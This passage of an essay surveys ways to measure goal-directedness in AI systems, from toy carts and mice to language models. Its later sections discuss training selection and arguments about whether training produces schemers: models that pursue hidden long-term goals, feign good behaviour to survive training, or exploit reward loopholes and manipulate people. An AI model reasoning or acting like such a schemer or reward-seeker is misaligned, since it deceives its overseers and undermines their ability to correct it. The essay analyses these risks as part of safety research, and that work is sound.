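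The agents in the theorem are also good at opposite goals. The same cart will try for at most 45 working commands or for more than 45, depending on what we ask. Similarly, a satnav can find a route to any address on its map without having a destination of its own. On the behavioural reading, we might say that such a system pursues each goal while it has that instruction. We still couldn't infer from its success what it would do without an instruction, or whether it has some further reason to follow instructions. A cart with its own goal of reaching its charger and a cart that goes wherever we send it both need to know the building, so finding a map in a cart does little to show which kind it is.

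The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes one. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history would encode the same probabilities, and we could extract them with the same bets. On the internal reading, a system that looked up its actions in this table would not be pursuing any of the goals.

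The goals in the proof may not require purposeful movement. Cifuentes notes that in the version of the proof for agents that can't see the whole state, an optimal agent can choose its bet on the first step and then move at random. Because there is no deadline, it will eventually return to the right place often enough to settle the bet. A time penalty would discourage random movement, but Cifuentes warns that the theorem might then no longer hold.

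## Using the actions as well as the score

Two carts can get the same score even if one drives straight to the lobby and waits there while the other bounces off the walls until it happens to arrive before the deadline. An observer who knows only that both arrived in time can't tell them apart, but could probably do so by watching them drive. Three measures of goal-directedness, one from 2018 and two from 2024, are based on a system's actions or its whole policy instead of its success alone.

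### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare devices, which react to their inputs, with agents, which choose actions that serve a goal. The weighted sum over all the devices is the device mixture, and a matching sum over all the goals on a list is the agent mixture. Write M_d for the probability that the device mixture gives to the whole sequence of actions, and M_g for the probability that the agent mixture gives to it. The observer starts at 50% for each side, so after seeing the actions

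P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

At each step, an agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, its error rate. The observer treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the only goal on the list is C (turn right every time), the probability of ten right turns under the agent mixture is the average of (1 − ε)¹⁰ over all error rates, which is 1/11.

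For the device side, suppose that each device has a fixed probability of turning right, the same at every junction, and that all values of that probability are equally likely. The device mixture then also gives ten right turns a probability of 1/11, so the observer stays at 50%. This seems right for a cart whose steering may be jammed.

If the observer had instead named the irregular route D in advance, a cart that took it would be easy to classify. The agent mixture still gives that route a probability of 1/11, but the device mixture gives it only 1/2,772, because a device with a fixed tendency to turn right is unlikely to make five right turns and five left turns in a particular order. The ratio is 252, which leaves the observer 99.6% confident that the cart is an agent.

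In the grid with four balloons, the researchers moved the triangle along various paths and calculated both probabilities. The factors below come from the values they report.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million |
| turned whenever it met a wall | device | at least 30 million |
| went straight to the magenta balloon | agent | about 940 |
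| took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | agent | about 98,000 |
| moved at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 |

The inefficient trip to the blue balloon is much stronger evidence of an agent than the perfect trip to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is harder to reach, which makes up for the poor route. The trip also contains more moves, which gives the devices more chances to predict badly. An observer who scored the trips by their efficiency would have ranked the magenta one higher.

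Neither hypothesis fits the random walk. The method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but assigning probability 1/4 to every move predicts the walk about 20 times better than the device mixture.

In another test, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then changed course for the green one. Devices predicted this movement better than agents with a single fixed goal, by a factor of about a trillion. When the researchers allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, agents predicted the same movement better than devices, by a factor of about 700 trillion.

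Orseau and colleagues also discuss some real systems, without calculating anything. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A more surprising case is AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go program that proposes moves from the current position. It is purely reactive, like a device, and it plays well even without the search that AlphaGo normally adds. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so the paper counts it as a system that strongly invites explanation by a goal.

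On the behavioural reading, that is a reasonable verdict. On the internal reading it may be wrong, because the network might recognise strong moves without representing what they lead to. The verdict also depends on ignoring the work an observer must do to get from "it wants to win" to an actual move, which is most of the difficulty of Go. The paper acknowledges a version of this problem, which is that everything may look like an agent if devices are penalised for computing time but agents are not penalised for planning. It suggests doubling the penalty on the length of the goal's description, but it's hard to see why doubling would be the right amount.

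The probabilities in *Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency* are meant to depend on the observer's background knowledge. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, since a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

### The most random policy that does as well

MacDermott and colleagues ask how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume that it pursues the goal than if we assume that it acts at random. Their baseline is chance instead of a list of devices.

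To predict anything from a goal, we need to know how well the system pursues it. So for each level of expected utility that some policy could reach, they construct the policy that reaches exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. This policy builds in no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts the real one. Its average log-probability for the system's actions, minus the average for uniformly random choice, is the system's maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.)

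Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. In this case, the most random policies choose each direction with probability proportional to exp(β × utility), where β says how strongly the mouse favours the cheese. The best predictor of this mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so

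e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) = 0.8,

which gives β = ln 2. The predictor gives probability 0.8 to the move that the mouse makes 80% of the time, and 0.2 to the other. Uniform choice gives 0.5 to both. Therefore

MEG = 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.28 bits.

The paper uses natural logarithms, which make this value 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and a mouse that ignores the cheese and picks a direction at random scores zero.

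Fitting β to the behaviour solves the problem of units. If we set β to 1, the formula would predict that a mouse goes to the cheese 88% of the time. Doubling both utilities would raise the prediction to 98%, so a mouse that always gets the cheese would seem more goal-directed, although the doubled utilities describe the same preferences. If we fit β instead, the fitted β halves when the utilities double, so the score stays the same.

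### When it agrees with Kosoy's g

Suppose a system makes one decision among N actions, of which n succeed, and it always picks the same successful action. The most random policy that always succeeds spreads its probability evenly over the n successful actions, so it gives the chosen one a probability of 1/n. A policy that sometimes failed would give it less. Random choice gives it 1/N. The score is

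MEG = log(1/n) − log(1/N) = log(N/n).

Kosoy's g, the success share in bits, equals this measure if the reference distribution gives each action equal probability. The success share is then n/N, and its negative logarithm is log(N/n). For example, if four of 64 doors lead outside, a system that always takes one of those four scores 4 bits on both measures.

MEG and g can disagree when a policy has to deal with several situations. The mouse has four fixed policies: go to the cheese, avoid it, always go left, or always go right. Only one always gets the cheese, so g is 2 bits with those four policies as the reference. MEG is 1 bit because the mouse makes only one choice between two directions per run, and MEG averages over the cheese's possible positions instead of adding the two cases.

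### Avoiding the cheese

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit for the goal of getting it, because the measure allows β to be negative and a large negative β predicts the mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that MEG measures how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident, and consistently missing the cheese is no more accidental than consistently getting it. They add that anyone who prefers a signed measure could make the score negative whenever the system does worse than random.

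We should probably use the sign when the question is whether the system pursues this particular goal. Without it, a high score means that the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese, but the mouse could either want the cheese or fear it. One reader of the paper liked the unsigned version because an AI that pursued human values and one that pursued their opposite would both get high scores, as they should if we are measuring goal-directedness instead of goodness.

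The same reader was less happy that the maximum score depends on the optimal policy being unique. If several policies are optimal, a system that follows one of them can do as well as possible at its goal and still score below the maximum. The reply was that the score should be lower in this case, because a system is more likely to follow one of many optimal policies by accident than to follow the only one. In the extreme case of a constant reward, every policy is optimal, and they shouldn't all get the highest score.

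That seems right if MEG measures evidence, but it makes "goal-directedness" a confusing name. The cart that turns right ten times scores 10 bits for goal C and 4 bits for goal B. A second cart that pursued B, and turned right at the last six junctions for no reason, would also score only 4 bits for B, even though it had pursued its goal perfectly.

### Where the actions drop out

MEG takes a whole policy as its input, but when the observer has named the utility function, it uses less of the policy than one might expect. In a single decision, the most random policies give each action a log-probability of

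β × (expected utility of the action) − a constant,

where the constant depends on β and the situation but not on what the system does. Averaging this over the system's actual actions gives β times the system's expected utility, minus the average constant. The actions have affected the result only through the expected utility they produce. The same cancellation works for sequences of decisions. It also shows up in the algorithm in the paper, which adjusts β by comparing the system's expected utility with the model's and needs nothing else from the policy.

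Suppose a cart gets a point for each right turn. One cart turns right at the first seven junctions and left at the last three, on every run. Another turns right with probability 0.7 at every junction. They behave very differently, but both average seven points, so both have a MEG of about 1.2 bits.

The derivation also shows that MEG changes smoothly as a policy gets close to optimal. Above the random policy's level of utility, MEG rises steadily with expected utility, though it can rise steeply near the maximum.

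For a named goal, then, MEG still relies on the average score but makes better use of it. Seven right turns out of ten gave 2.5 bits on Kosoy's measure, which lumps seven together with eight, nine and ten. MEG gives 1.2 bits because it uses the exact figure of seven. But MEG can't be negative, because it assumes whichever level of competence fits best. Earlier, seven right turns halved the odds that a cart pursued right turns, because we knew that a cart pursuing them would normally make nine. MEG doesn't take that into account, so it treats the cart as a mediocre pursuer of right turns.

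MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating MEG from recorded runs and describe the estimate as unbiased. That holds for any fixed level of competence, but choosing the best level after seeing the runs pushes the estimate up, which matters when we have only a few runs. A cart that tosses a coin at each of ten junctions has a true MEG of zero, yet the estimate from a single run averages about 0.8 bits, because the cart usually doesn't make exactly five right turns.

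### Searching for the goal

The actions matter much more when nobody has named the goal. MacDermott and colleagues also define MEG for a set of possible utility functions, as the highest score any of them gets. They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent tries to cross from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff between them. Wind sometimes blows the agent towards the edge. The researchers gave the agent between one and four goal squares, calculated an optimal policy for each setup, and trained a small neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the policy.

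| Goal squares | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The scores use natural logarithms. Adding goal squares makes the task easier and generally lowers the score for the actual reward, though the fourth square raises it slightly. The score in the last column hardly changes, because an optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares and ignores the others. A utility function that rewards only those nearest squares predicts the agent's route better than the actual reward does. With one goal square, the network did worse than the actual reward. This shows that the search can miss the best utility function, as the paper warns, so it gives only a lower bound.

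Another test used policies that sometimes act randomly. One that did so 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for the environment's own reward but 26.1 for the best utility function found. The first figure depends only on expected utility, so it was probably low because random moves next to a cliff lose a lot of reward. The agent's other moves were still very predictable, and a different utility function could reflect that.

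But this search has the same weakness as any method that chooses a goal to fit the behaviour. Kosoy corrects for this by subtracting the length of the goal's description, and Orseau and colleagues do so by dividing the agents' prior probability among the goals on the list. MEG takes the best goal without a similar correction. The paper instead restricts what the utility function can depend on. It can depend on where the agent goes, for example, but not directly on the agent's own actions, since every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a goal that just describes its actions. This restriction doesn't help if where the agent goes reveals its actions. If each of the cart's 1,024 routes ended in a different room, a cart that always took the same route would score 10 bits for the goal of reaching the room at the end of it.

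The choice of what to measure can also make a score too low. If the cart is looking for warm rooms and we record only the rooms' colour, we may find no sign of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a system may be goal-directed even when that evidence is missing.

They also prove that MEG can't always distinguish a system's final goal from the intermediate steps towards it. Suppose a cart's goal is to charge its battery, and whether it charges depends only on which room it ends up in. Then its MEG for rooms is at least as high as its MEG for charging. This helps an observer who can't wait for the final outcome, because a system that pursues a long-term goal must also appear to pursue the earlier states that determine whether the goal is achieved. But a high score for reaching a room isn't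 evidence that reaching the room is the cart's final goal.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) takes this problem much further, arguing that we can't generally distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific one without precise definitions, which are impractical outside toy examples. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player might want to win or to win by a certain margin. The paper also describes a corridor with no cheese, where wandering at random and searching for cheese are indistinguishable.

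MEG is zero for every mouse in the empty corridor. That correctly reflects the evidence for a mouse that wanders. It's less satisfactory for a mouse that smells old cheese and searches every corner, because MEG evaluates the mouse's actions in the real corridor rather than the one the mouse believes it is in.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. This weakens MacDermott and colleagues' measure less than it seems to, because they already present it as evidence relative to a choice of variables. Someone who holds the behavioural reading can accept that fit with a model is all there is to measure, but someone who holds the internal reading will reply that the mouse either represents the cheese or doesn't, even if our models fit badly.

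### Policies that suit many rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid choosing a goal at all. They ask whether a policy looks like the kind of policy that pursues *some* goal, and compare three ways of generating policies:

- choose an action at random for every state;
- assign a random reward to every state or transition, then find a policy that is optimal (or nearly so) for those rewards;
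- assign random rewards to only some states or transitions, with almost nothing elsewhere, then find an optimal policy.

The last method produces sparse rewards, which stand in for simple goals because they take less effort to specify. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probability under one of the reward-based methods to its probability under random actions. We can also compare sparse rewards with dense ones to see whether the policy suits a simple goal in particular.

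An example with two rooms shows how the ratio works. At each step, a cart can stay where it is or move to the other room, so there are four fixed policies, each with probability 1/4 under random actions. Each room is assigned a random reward, which the cart receives for every step it spends there. The best policy is to go to the better room and stay. Each room is equally likely to be better, so "settle in the first room" and "settle in the second room" each have probability 1/2 of being optimal, and each has a ratio of 2. "Stay wherever you are" and "keep switching rooms" are optimal only if the rewards are exactly equal, so each has a ratio of 0.

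The method averages over rewards instead of picking the best one, so it automatically penalises fitting the goal to the behaviour. If each possible turn at each of the cart's ten junctions has its own independent random reward, every route has a ratio of 1, just as it did when the cart's goal could be any exact route. The measure can detect goal-directedness only in environments where some policies suit many more rewards than other policies do.

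Listing all the policies and rewards is possible only in toy examples, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by two of the methods and train a classifier to predict which method produced each one. If the classifier is accurate, its odds equal the ratio. For example, if it assigns a policy an 80% chance of having come from random rewards, the ratio for that policy is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

They first generated 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. An action taken in a given state always had the same result, and every state had an action that left the system where it was. For half of the problems, they found a policy by solving the problem for a random reward. For the other half, they chose a policy at random. The most useful clue for the classifier was how often a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach from the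 ones it visited. Policies from random rewards stayed in the same state less often and could reach more states, as earlier work by Alex Turner and colleagues on power-seeking had predicted.

The same clues weren't enough to tell sparse rewards from dense ones, though. In less structured problems, with random connections between states, even the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times across 10,000 random rewards. In such an environment, as with the cart's junctions, a policy that pursues a goal looks much like any other.

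### Taxis and language models

The next test used Taxi, a standard problem in which a taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on dense random rewards and 50 on sparse ones, with rewards in only 1% of states. Their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. To find out whether the classifiers had learned to recognise goal-directedness or some other difference between the groups, the researchers tried them on new policies.

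The researchers expected a policy trained on Taxi's normal reward to look sparse, because the only large reward is for delivering the passenger, but the classifiers rated it as dense. They suggest this is because the taxi can earn the delivery reward only once, whereas a policy trained on random sparse rewards can return to them and collect them repeatedly.

More worryingly, they sabotaged some policies by changing 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the ratings barely changed. They also swapped the actions in pairs, so that the taxi drove north instead of south and east instead of west. The ratings still didn't change, even though a taxi driving this way wouldn't deliver any passengers. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were responding to something else, such as how often the taxi stayed where it was. They call the Taxi results inconclusive.

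An earlier round of the experiment had looked more promising. It compared example policies trained on dense rewards with others trained on sparse rewards, which came only in final states. Each example policy was trained for 1,000 episodes. The classifier rated normal Taxi policies as more like the sparse group, as expected, until about 10,000 episodes of training, after which their ratings declined. More training shouldn't make a policy pursue its goal less, so the classifier may have been partly detecting how long a policy had trained. In the later round, the ratings didn't change with the length of training, but they were at the dense end of the scale.

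The last experiment used Llama-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023. Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the *loss* measures how wrong the predictions are. Xu and Rivera trained copies of the model further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The loss counted every token in a text for some copies, and only one or ten random tokens for others. Xu and Rivera then used a classifier to try to identify which kind of loss each copy was trained with from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

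The researchers tested the classifier on models trained on a different set of mathematics problems. The classifier correctly rated the one-token models most sparse, the ten-token models next and the all-token models last. It also rated a model trained by direct preference optimisation, a method that gives one training signal per text, as sparse about 66% of the time.

This is decent evidence that the sparsity of the training loss leaves a detectable trace inside a model, and that the trace carries over from one set of mathematics problems to another. But we can learn little about goals from it. In the small decision problems, a sparse reward represented a simple goal, such as reaching one particular state. A loss on one random token doesn't set such a goal, because the token changes from text to text, and over many texts the model learns to make the same predictions as one trained on every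 token, only with less feedback per text. The classifier could be detecting how much the model has changed or how noisy its training was. Xu and Rivera warn that it may have picked up features of the training process, and they tested only one model. To connect the trace to goals, we would need to show that the models trained on sparse losses also plan further ahead, or change their behaviour more when its consequences change.

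### Ability and effort

None of these measures cleanly separates how hard a system tries from how able it is. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might not care much about cheese, or might care a great deal and have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure the system's ability separately and then ask how much of it the system uses:

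GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

A system that does its best gets 1, even if its best is poor, and one that does no better than random gets 0.

The researchers gave language models simulated blocks and asked them to build the tallest tower they could from two blocks. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so it needed several to be confident. The researchers also gave each model a separate task, estimating the height of one block, to find out how well it could measure. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always used the two blocks it believed to be tallest. If random towers averaged 15 cm, this builder averaged 18 cm and the model managed 17 cm, the model's score would be 2/3.

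The eight models they tested, all available by spring 2025 and now old, mostly scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, although the same models measured more carefully when it was the whole task. Encouraging the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

This measure tests something different from the other three. The researchers told the models what the goal was, so they were testing how fully the models pursued that goal, not whether the models had another one. A system that follows a good habit can also get full marks. Everitt and colleagues noticed this problem in one of their comparison measures, which counts how many times a model measures a block before it stops. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, which makes them look very persistent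 on this count.

Separating ability from effort also helps to interpret tests that compare a system's actions directly with the best ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measured how often language models chose an optimal move while navigating grids towards a goal. They did so less often in larger grids, in grids with more obstacles and, within the larger grids, when they were further from the goal. Either a lack of effort towards distant goals or an inability to find the way to them would produce that pattern.

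## When training has already selected for success

Engineers usually train a system until it scores well, and if it never does, they change something and start again. The finished system is therefore almost certain to score well whether or not it pursues the goal, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

To judge whether such a system has the goal, we need to know how common the goal is among systems this kind of training produces. That depends on whether the training discarded the systems that failed or changed them until they succeeded.

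### Filtering and shaping

Suppose a workshop uses *filtering* on 1,000 carts, meaning it tests each cart once and scraps those that fail. Ten of the carts pursue the goal and always succeed, while the other 990 follow habits and succeed 1% of the time. The workshop keeps all ten pursuers and about ten of the others, so about 50% of the remaining carts pursue the goal. If the habits worked only 0.1% of the time, about one of the 990 would pass, and about 91% of the remaining carts would pursue the goal.

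Another workshop starts with the same carts but scraps none of them. Instead, in a process called *shaping*, a mechanic adjusts the habits of any cart that fails and tests it again, until all 1,000 succeed. Only ten of them pursue the goal, so the share is still 1%.

Many workshops would do some of both, adjusting the carts for a while and then scrapping those that still fail. The result depends on how many of the carts with habits succeed by the end:

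| Carts with habits that succeed by the end | Share of successful carts that pursue the goal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

Keeping only the carts that pass multiplies the odds of 1 to 99 by 100, as Bayes' rule does. But this calculation assumes that we know how many of the workshop's original carts pursued the goal. If none did, about ten would still pass by habit, and a customer who saw one of those ten would see the same perfect run. The number of carts that passed is more informative than one cart's run. We would expect about 20 to pass if ten carts pursued the goal and about ten if none did. Exactly 20 carts passing is about 70 times more probable if ten pursued the goal than if none did.

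Engineers train neural networks mainly by shaping them. In gradient descent, the standard method, a program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's errors on the training examples, adjusts the weights to reduce those errors, and repeats this many times. This usually improves a clumsy behavior instead of eliminating it. Engineers also filter networks when they abandon a bad run or pick the best of several finished networks.

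Shaping can change the share of pursuers, although it didn't in the second workshop. If the adjustments turned a tenth of the carts with habits into pursuers, 109 of the 1,000 carts would pursue the goal, or about 11%. Training could also turn pursuers into carts with habits. A cart that plans the same route every day might lose time by consulting its map, and training might gradually replace the planning with a memorised list of turns. All these carts succeed, so we can't tell from their scores which changes took place.

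### Different motives, same behaviour

The AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris have proposed the behavioural selection model, a way to work out what kinds of system could emerge from such training. Mallen explains it further in *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. The model deals with "cognitive patterns", meaning roughly any part of an AI's thinking that affects what it does. A pattern's actions can lead training to preserve it, so that it still influences the AI in deployment. The aim is to identify the patterns whose actions would do most to preserve them.

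Mallen gives three main answers. *Fitness-seekers* want reward for its own sake, or the influence in deployment that follows from it. *Schemers* have some other long-term goal, and seek reward because it will get them deployed with the power to pursue that goal. *Kludges* are collections of narrower aims, or in the simplest case habits, that happen to earn reward in training, such as flattering the user or writing a program that contains the answers to its own test cases.

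Suppose a trainer gives the cart a point for each right turn and releases it from the building once it gets full marks. Three kinds of cart would each make ten right turns, for different reasons. A fitness-seeking cart turns right because it wants points. A scheming cart turns right so that the trainer will let it out, because it wants to drive to the coast. A kludge might hug the right-hand wall in narrow corridors and head for the light in wide ones, where the windows all happen to be on the right.

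The model assumes that one course of action in training does better than any other. If so, every optimal pattern produces it, and we can't infer from any amount of success in training which pattern is responsible. The patterns would still behave very differently in deployment. Mallen's example is an AI that exploits loopholes to get reward it hasn't earned. If it does so because reward is its goal, a more capable version might look for new ways to get it, including manipulating people. A kludge that had learned to exploit a few loopholes in training would be much less likely to invent new strategies.

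Mallen compares this with human motives. Our ancestors' way of life favoured a desire for status in some people and strong curiosity in others, and these motives now lead people to quite different careers. The model leaves out culture, though, which shapes much of what people want. Mallen expects something similar in AIs once they can remember more and communicate better. The model also leaves out the effect of an AI's reflection on its own motives, which Mallen thinks might matter most.

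Even without those complications, the model lists policy classes but gives no base rates. In practice, the classes probably wouldn't score exactly the same. A kludge needs a suitable habit for each kind of situation, so it is more likely to fail when training is varied. A system that seeks reward has to spend time working out what will be rewarded, and it can get this wrong. Christiano's argument that reward-seekers would outscore systems devoted to the task concerns one such difference. To estimate base rates, we would have to know how large these differences are and how easily training can produce each class.

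### The bottle cap

Selection can also make an object very good at something without making it pursue anything. Daniel Filan, in *bottle caps aren't optimisers*, considers definitions on which a system optimises something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap meets this condition, because water stays in the bottle far more reliably with the cap on than with no cap or a cap with a hole in it. But the cap is a rigid object, and whoever designed it to keep the water in did the optimising.

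If we took randomly shaped pieces of plastic as the reference distribution, hardly any would seal the bottle, so the success share would be tiny. We could conclude that the cap's shape didn't arise by chance, but not that the cap has a goal, because the reference distribution left out objects that somebody else had shaped to seal bottles.

Filan admits that this example doesn't defeat Yudkowsky's definition, which excludes anything with a simpler description that doesn't involve optimising, such as "a rigid object of this shape". So he adds a more complicated object, his own liver. Without it he would die and earn no money, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would make him much richer. By the same test, his liver optimises his bank balance. But it has this effect because evolution produced livers that keep people alive, and people who are alive can earn money.

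One reader suggested calling things like bottle caps and livers "downstream" of an optimiser. Filan answered that, under the reader's definition, the earth's crust would be downstream of an optimiser for the number of Holiday Inns, because there would be no hotels without it. The reader then added that the optimiser must be one of the object's causes, which rules out the earth's crust and fits trained systems well. When a trained system succeeds, we know that an optimising process helped produce the system, but not whether the system itself optimises anything.

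Another reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing equipment, determined to stay on the bottle. It would look like an ordinary cap until someone tried to remove it, when it would resist attempts that an ordinary cap could not. Filan would rather identify optimisers by their internal workings, so that we could recognise them before running them. In a later review of his essay, he said that he knew of no definition that made this possible.

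The test also fails in the other direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan points out that something can be an optimiser even if the outcome would have been just as good without it. Suppose a cart tries to reach the lobby and gets there unaided, but a hidden rail would have guided it there if it had stopped trying. Its arrival is no evidence that it was pursuing the lobby, since it would have arrived anyway.

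The forum essay *Optimisation* similarly distinguishes things that achieve an outcome by predicting how to bring it about from things whose behaviour was selected for achieving it. It adds that every predictor came from a selection process. Evolution produced livers, which don't plan, but it also produced people, who do. So knowing that a system owes its success to selection is not by itself a reason to think it doesn't plan.

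### Many goals that earn high reward

The counting argument for expecting training to produce schemers is about capable systems that know they are in training and can plan ahead. Suppose such a system wants to cover the moon in statues. It is more likely to succeed if it gets through training with this goal intact, so it should score well for now. The same reasoning works for almost any other long-term goal, so on this argument there are many more possible goals for schemers than for other systems that score well.

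Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this with three figures from Christianity, with God standing for the trainers. A model like Christ behaves well because it wants exactly what God wants. A model like Martin Luther behaves well because it has learned to follow the Bible. A model like Blaise Pascal can want anything, and behaves well because it expects to be punished otherwise. Hubinger counts one possible Christ, several Luthers (who could refer to the Bible in different ways), and a vast number of Pascals.

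Carlsmith calls inferring a probability directly from this count the "strict" counting argument. He doesn't rely on it, because training might favour one class over another, and gives more weight to a "hazy" version. He argues that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think training avoids them. He concedes that this argument is not very principled.

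Both versions depend on scheming being a good strategy. If training would change the system's goal anyway, behaving well now won't help it achieve that goal later. And if the system can't plan that far ahead, its long-term goals won't make it score well, so most of the goals are no longer counted.

### The same count applied to sums

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* attacks the step from counts to probabilities with a parody about overfitting, which is when a network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. In its addition example, each problem has 19,999 possible answers, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from problems to answers. About 10^430,096,561 of them get all 992 training examples right, and only one of those also gets every other problem right. By this count, larger networks should also do worse, because they can represent more of the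 bad functions, but in practice wider networks usually do better.

Networks can overfit, so this needs another explanation. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues "poisoned" networks by rewarding them for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The poisoned networks got almost every training example right but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network scored 98.5%. The poisoned networks' weights were often close to the ordinary network's, yet ordinary training didn't produce any of them.

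So training clearly doesn't choose evenly among the functions that fit. Hubinger replied that we should never have counted functions, because several different programs or settings of a network's weights can compute the same function, and simple functions have more of them. For example, suppose we write very long programs by tossing a coin for each bit. A program that memorises the 992 answers needs about 14 bits for each, or about 14,000 bits in total, and its output on other problems can be anything. Suppose a program that really adds takes 1,000 bits and ignores the rest. The chance of writing the adding program is 2^(−1,000), while the chance of writing a memorising one is about 2^(−14,000). Adding programs are therefore about 2^13,000 times more common, even though memorising programs compute almost all the *functions* that fit the examples.

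Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that networks will generalise. Byrnes argued in the comments that counting programs may still favour schemers. An instruction to pursue whatever goal comes next is shorter than one that also spells out the intended goal, and the bits that follow can be anything. Unlike a memoriser, a schemer also doesn't have to store the right answers, because it can work them out when it sees that giving them serves its goal.

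This seems right, and it means the parody doesn't refute the original argument. But it shows only that a properly weighted count *might* favour schemers. A schemer needs to be able to plan and understand its situation, and both abilities take many bits to specify. Byrnes answers that the argument is about powerful systems, which would have these abilities anyway. He grants that deception takes extra computation, since a schemer must track both the truth and its story, but he thinks this may make very little difference.

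### Which goals does training favour?

Belrose and Pope think that what we know about neural networks is evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle clues suggest that it could misbehave without being caught. Large networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which might struggle with long chains of reasoning. They put the probability that future systems will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, which seems far too confident. Both tendencies are real, but a system that can plan a research project can already handle long chains of reasoning to some extent, and nobody has measured how strongly the tendency towards smaller changes in output would hinder a schemer's change in behaviour.

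Carlsmith replied that the success of neural networks shows that training is biased against overfitting, but that we need to know what the bias favours before we can say whether it also works against schemers. If it favours simplicity, for example, it might favour schemers with very simple goals.

A game-playing agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. Countless strange goals would have fitted its training, but it learned a simple goal close to the intended one. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin. This is encouraging evidence about which simple goals training produces. It is less relevant to schemers, because the agent did not know it was in training and so could not have schemed.

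In a similar exchange under *counting arguments in ai safety*, one reader argued that, of all the weight settings of a gigantic network that would produce a superintelligence, only a vanishing fraction would produce a friendly one. The post's author replied that, by the same reasoning, intelligent animals should almost never have legs, because very few of the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Evolution keeps producing legs anyway because they are useful. The author thought we don't know how hard it would be to design a training process that produces friendliness as reliably.

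The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog is trying to eat flies or small black dots. Where the dots are all flies, the frog catches the same number whichever it is trying to eat. Belrose and Pope take this as a sign that there is no precise fact about the frog's goal. They hold a version of the behavioural reading and think it's a mistake to picture training as picking a goal from a long list and putting it into a slot in the system.

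Their example is a program that plans hospital operations. It uses a language model to generate a number of plans and another model to estimate how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest risk. If it generated enough plans, it might instruct the staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. The program contains an explicit objective and searches for plans that satisfy it, but it doesn't hack into computers or blackmail anyone to prevent lawsuits. So even if we could count the objectives a system might contain, we wouldn't know how many of them would make it scheme.

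The example is a good reason not to assume that every internal objective becomes a grand ambition, but the problem remains. Someone who defines goals by behaviour can still ask how many of the policies that succeed in training would deceive people or seize power elsewhere, and how likely training is to produce each one.

### Measuring volume

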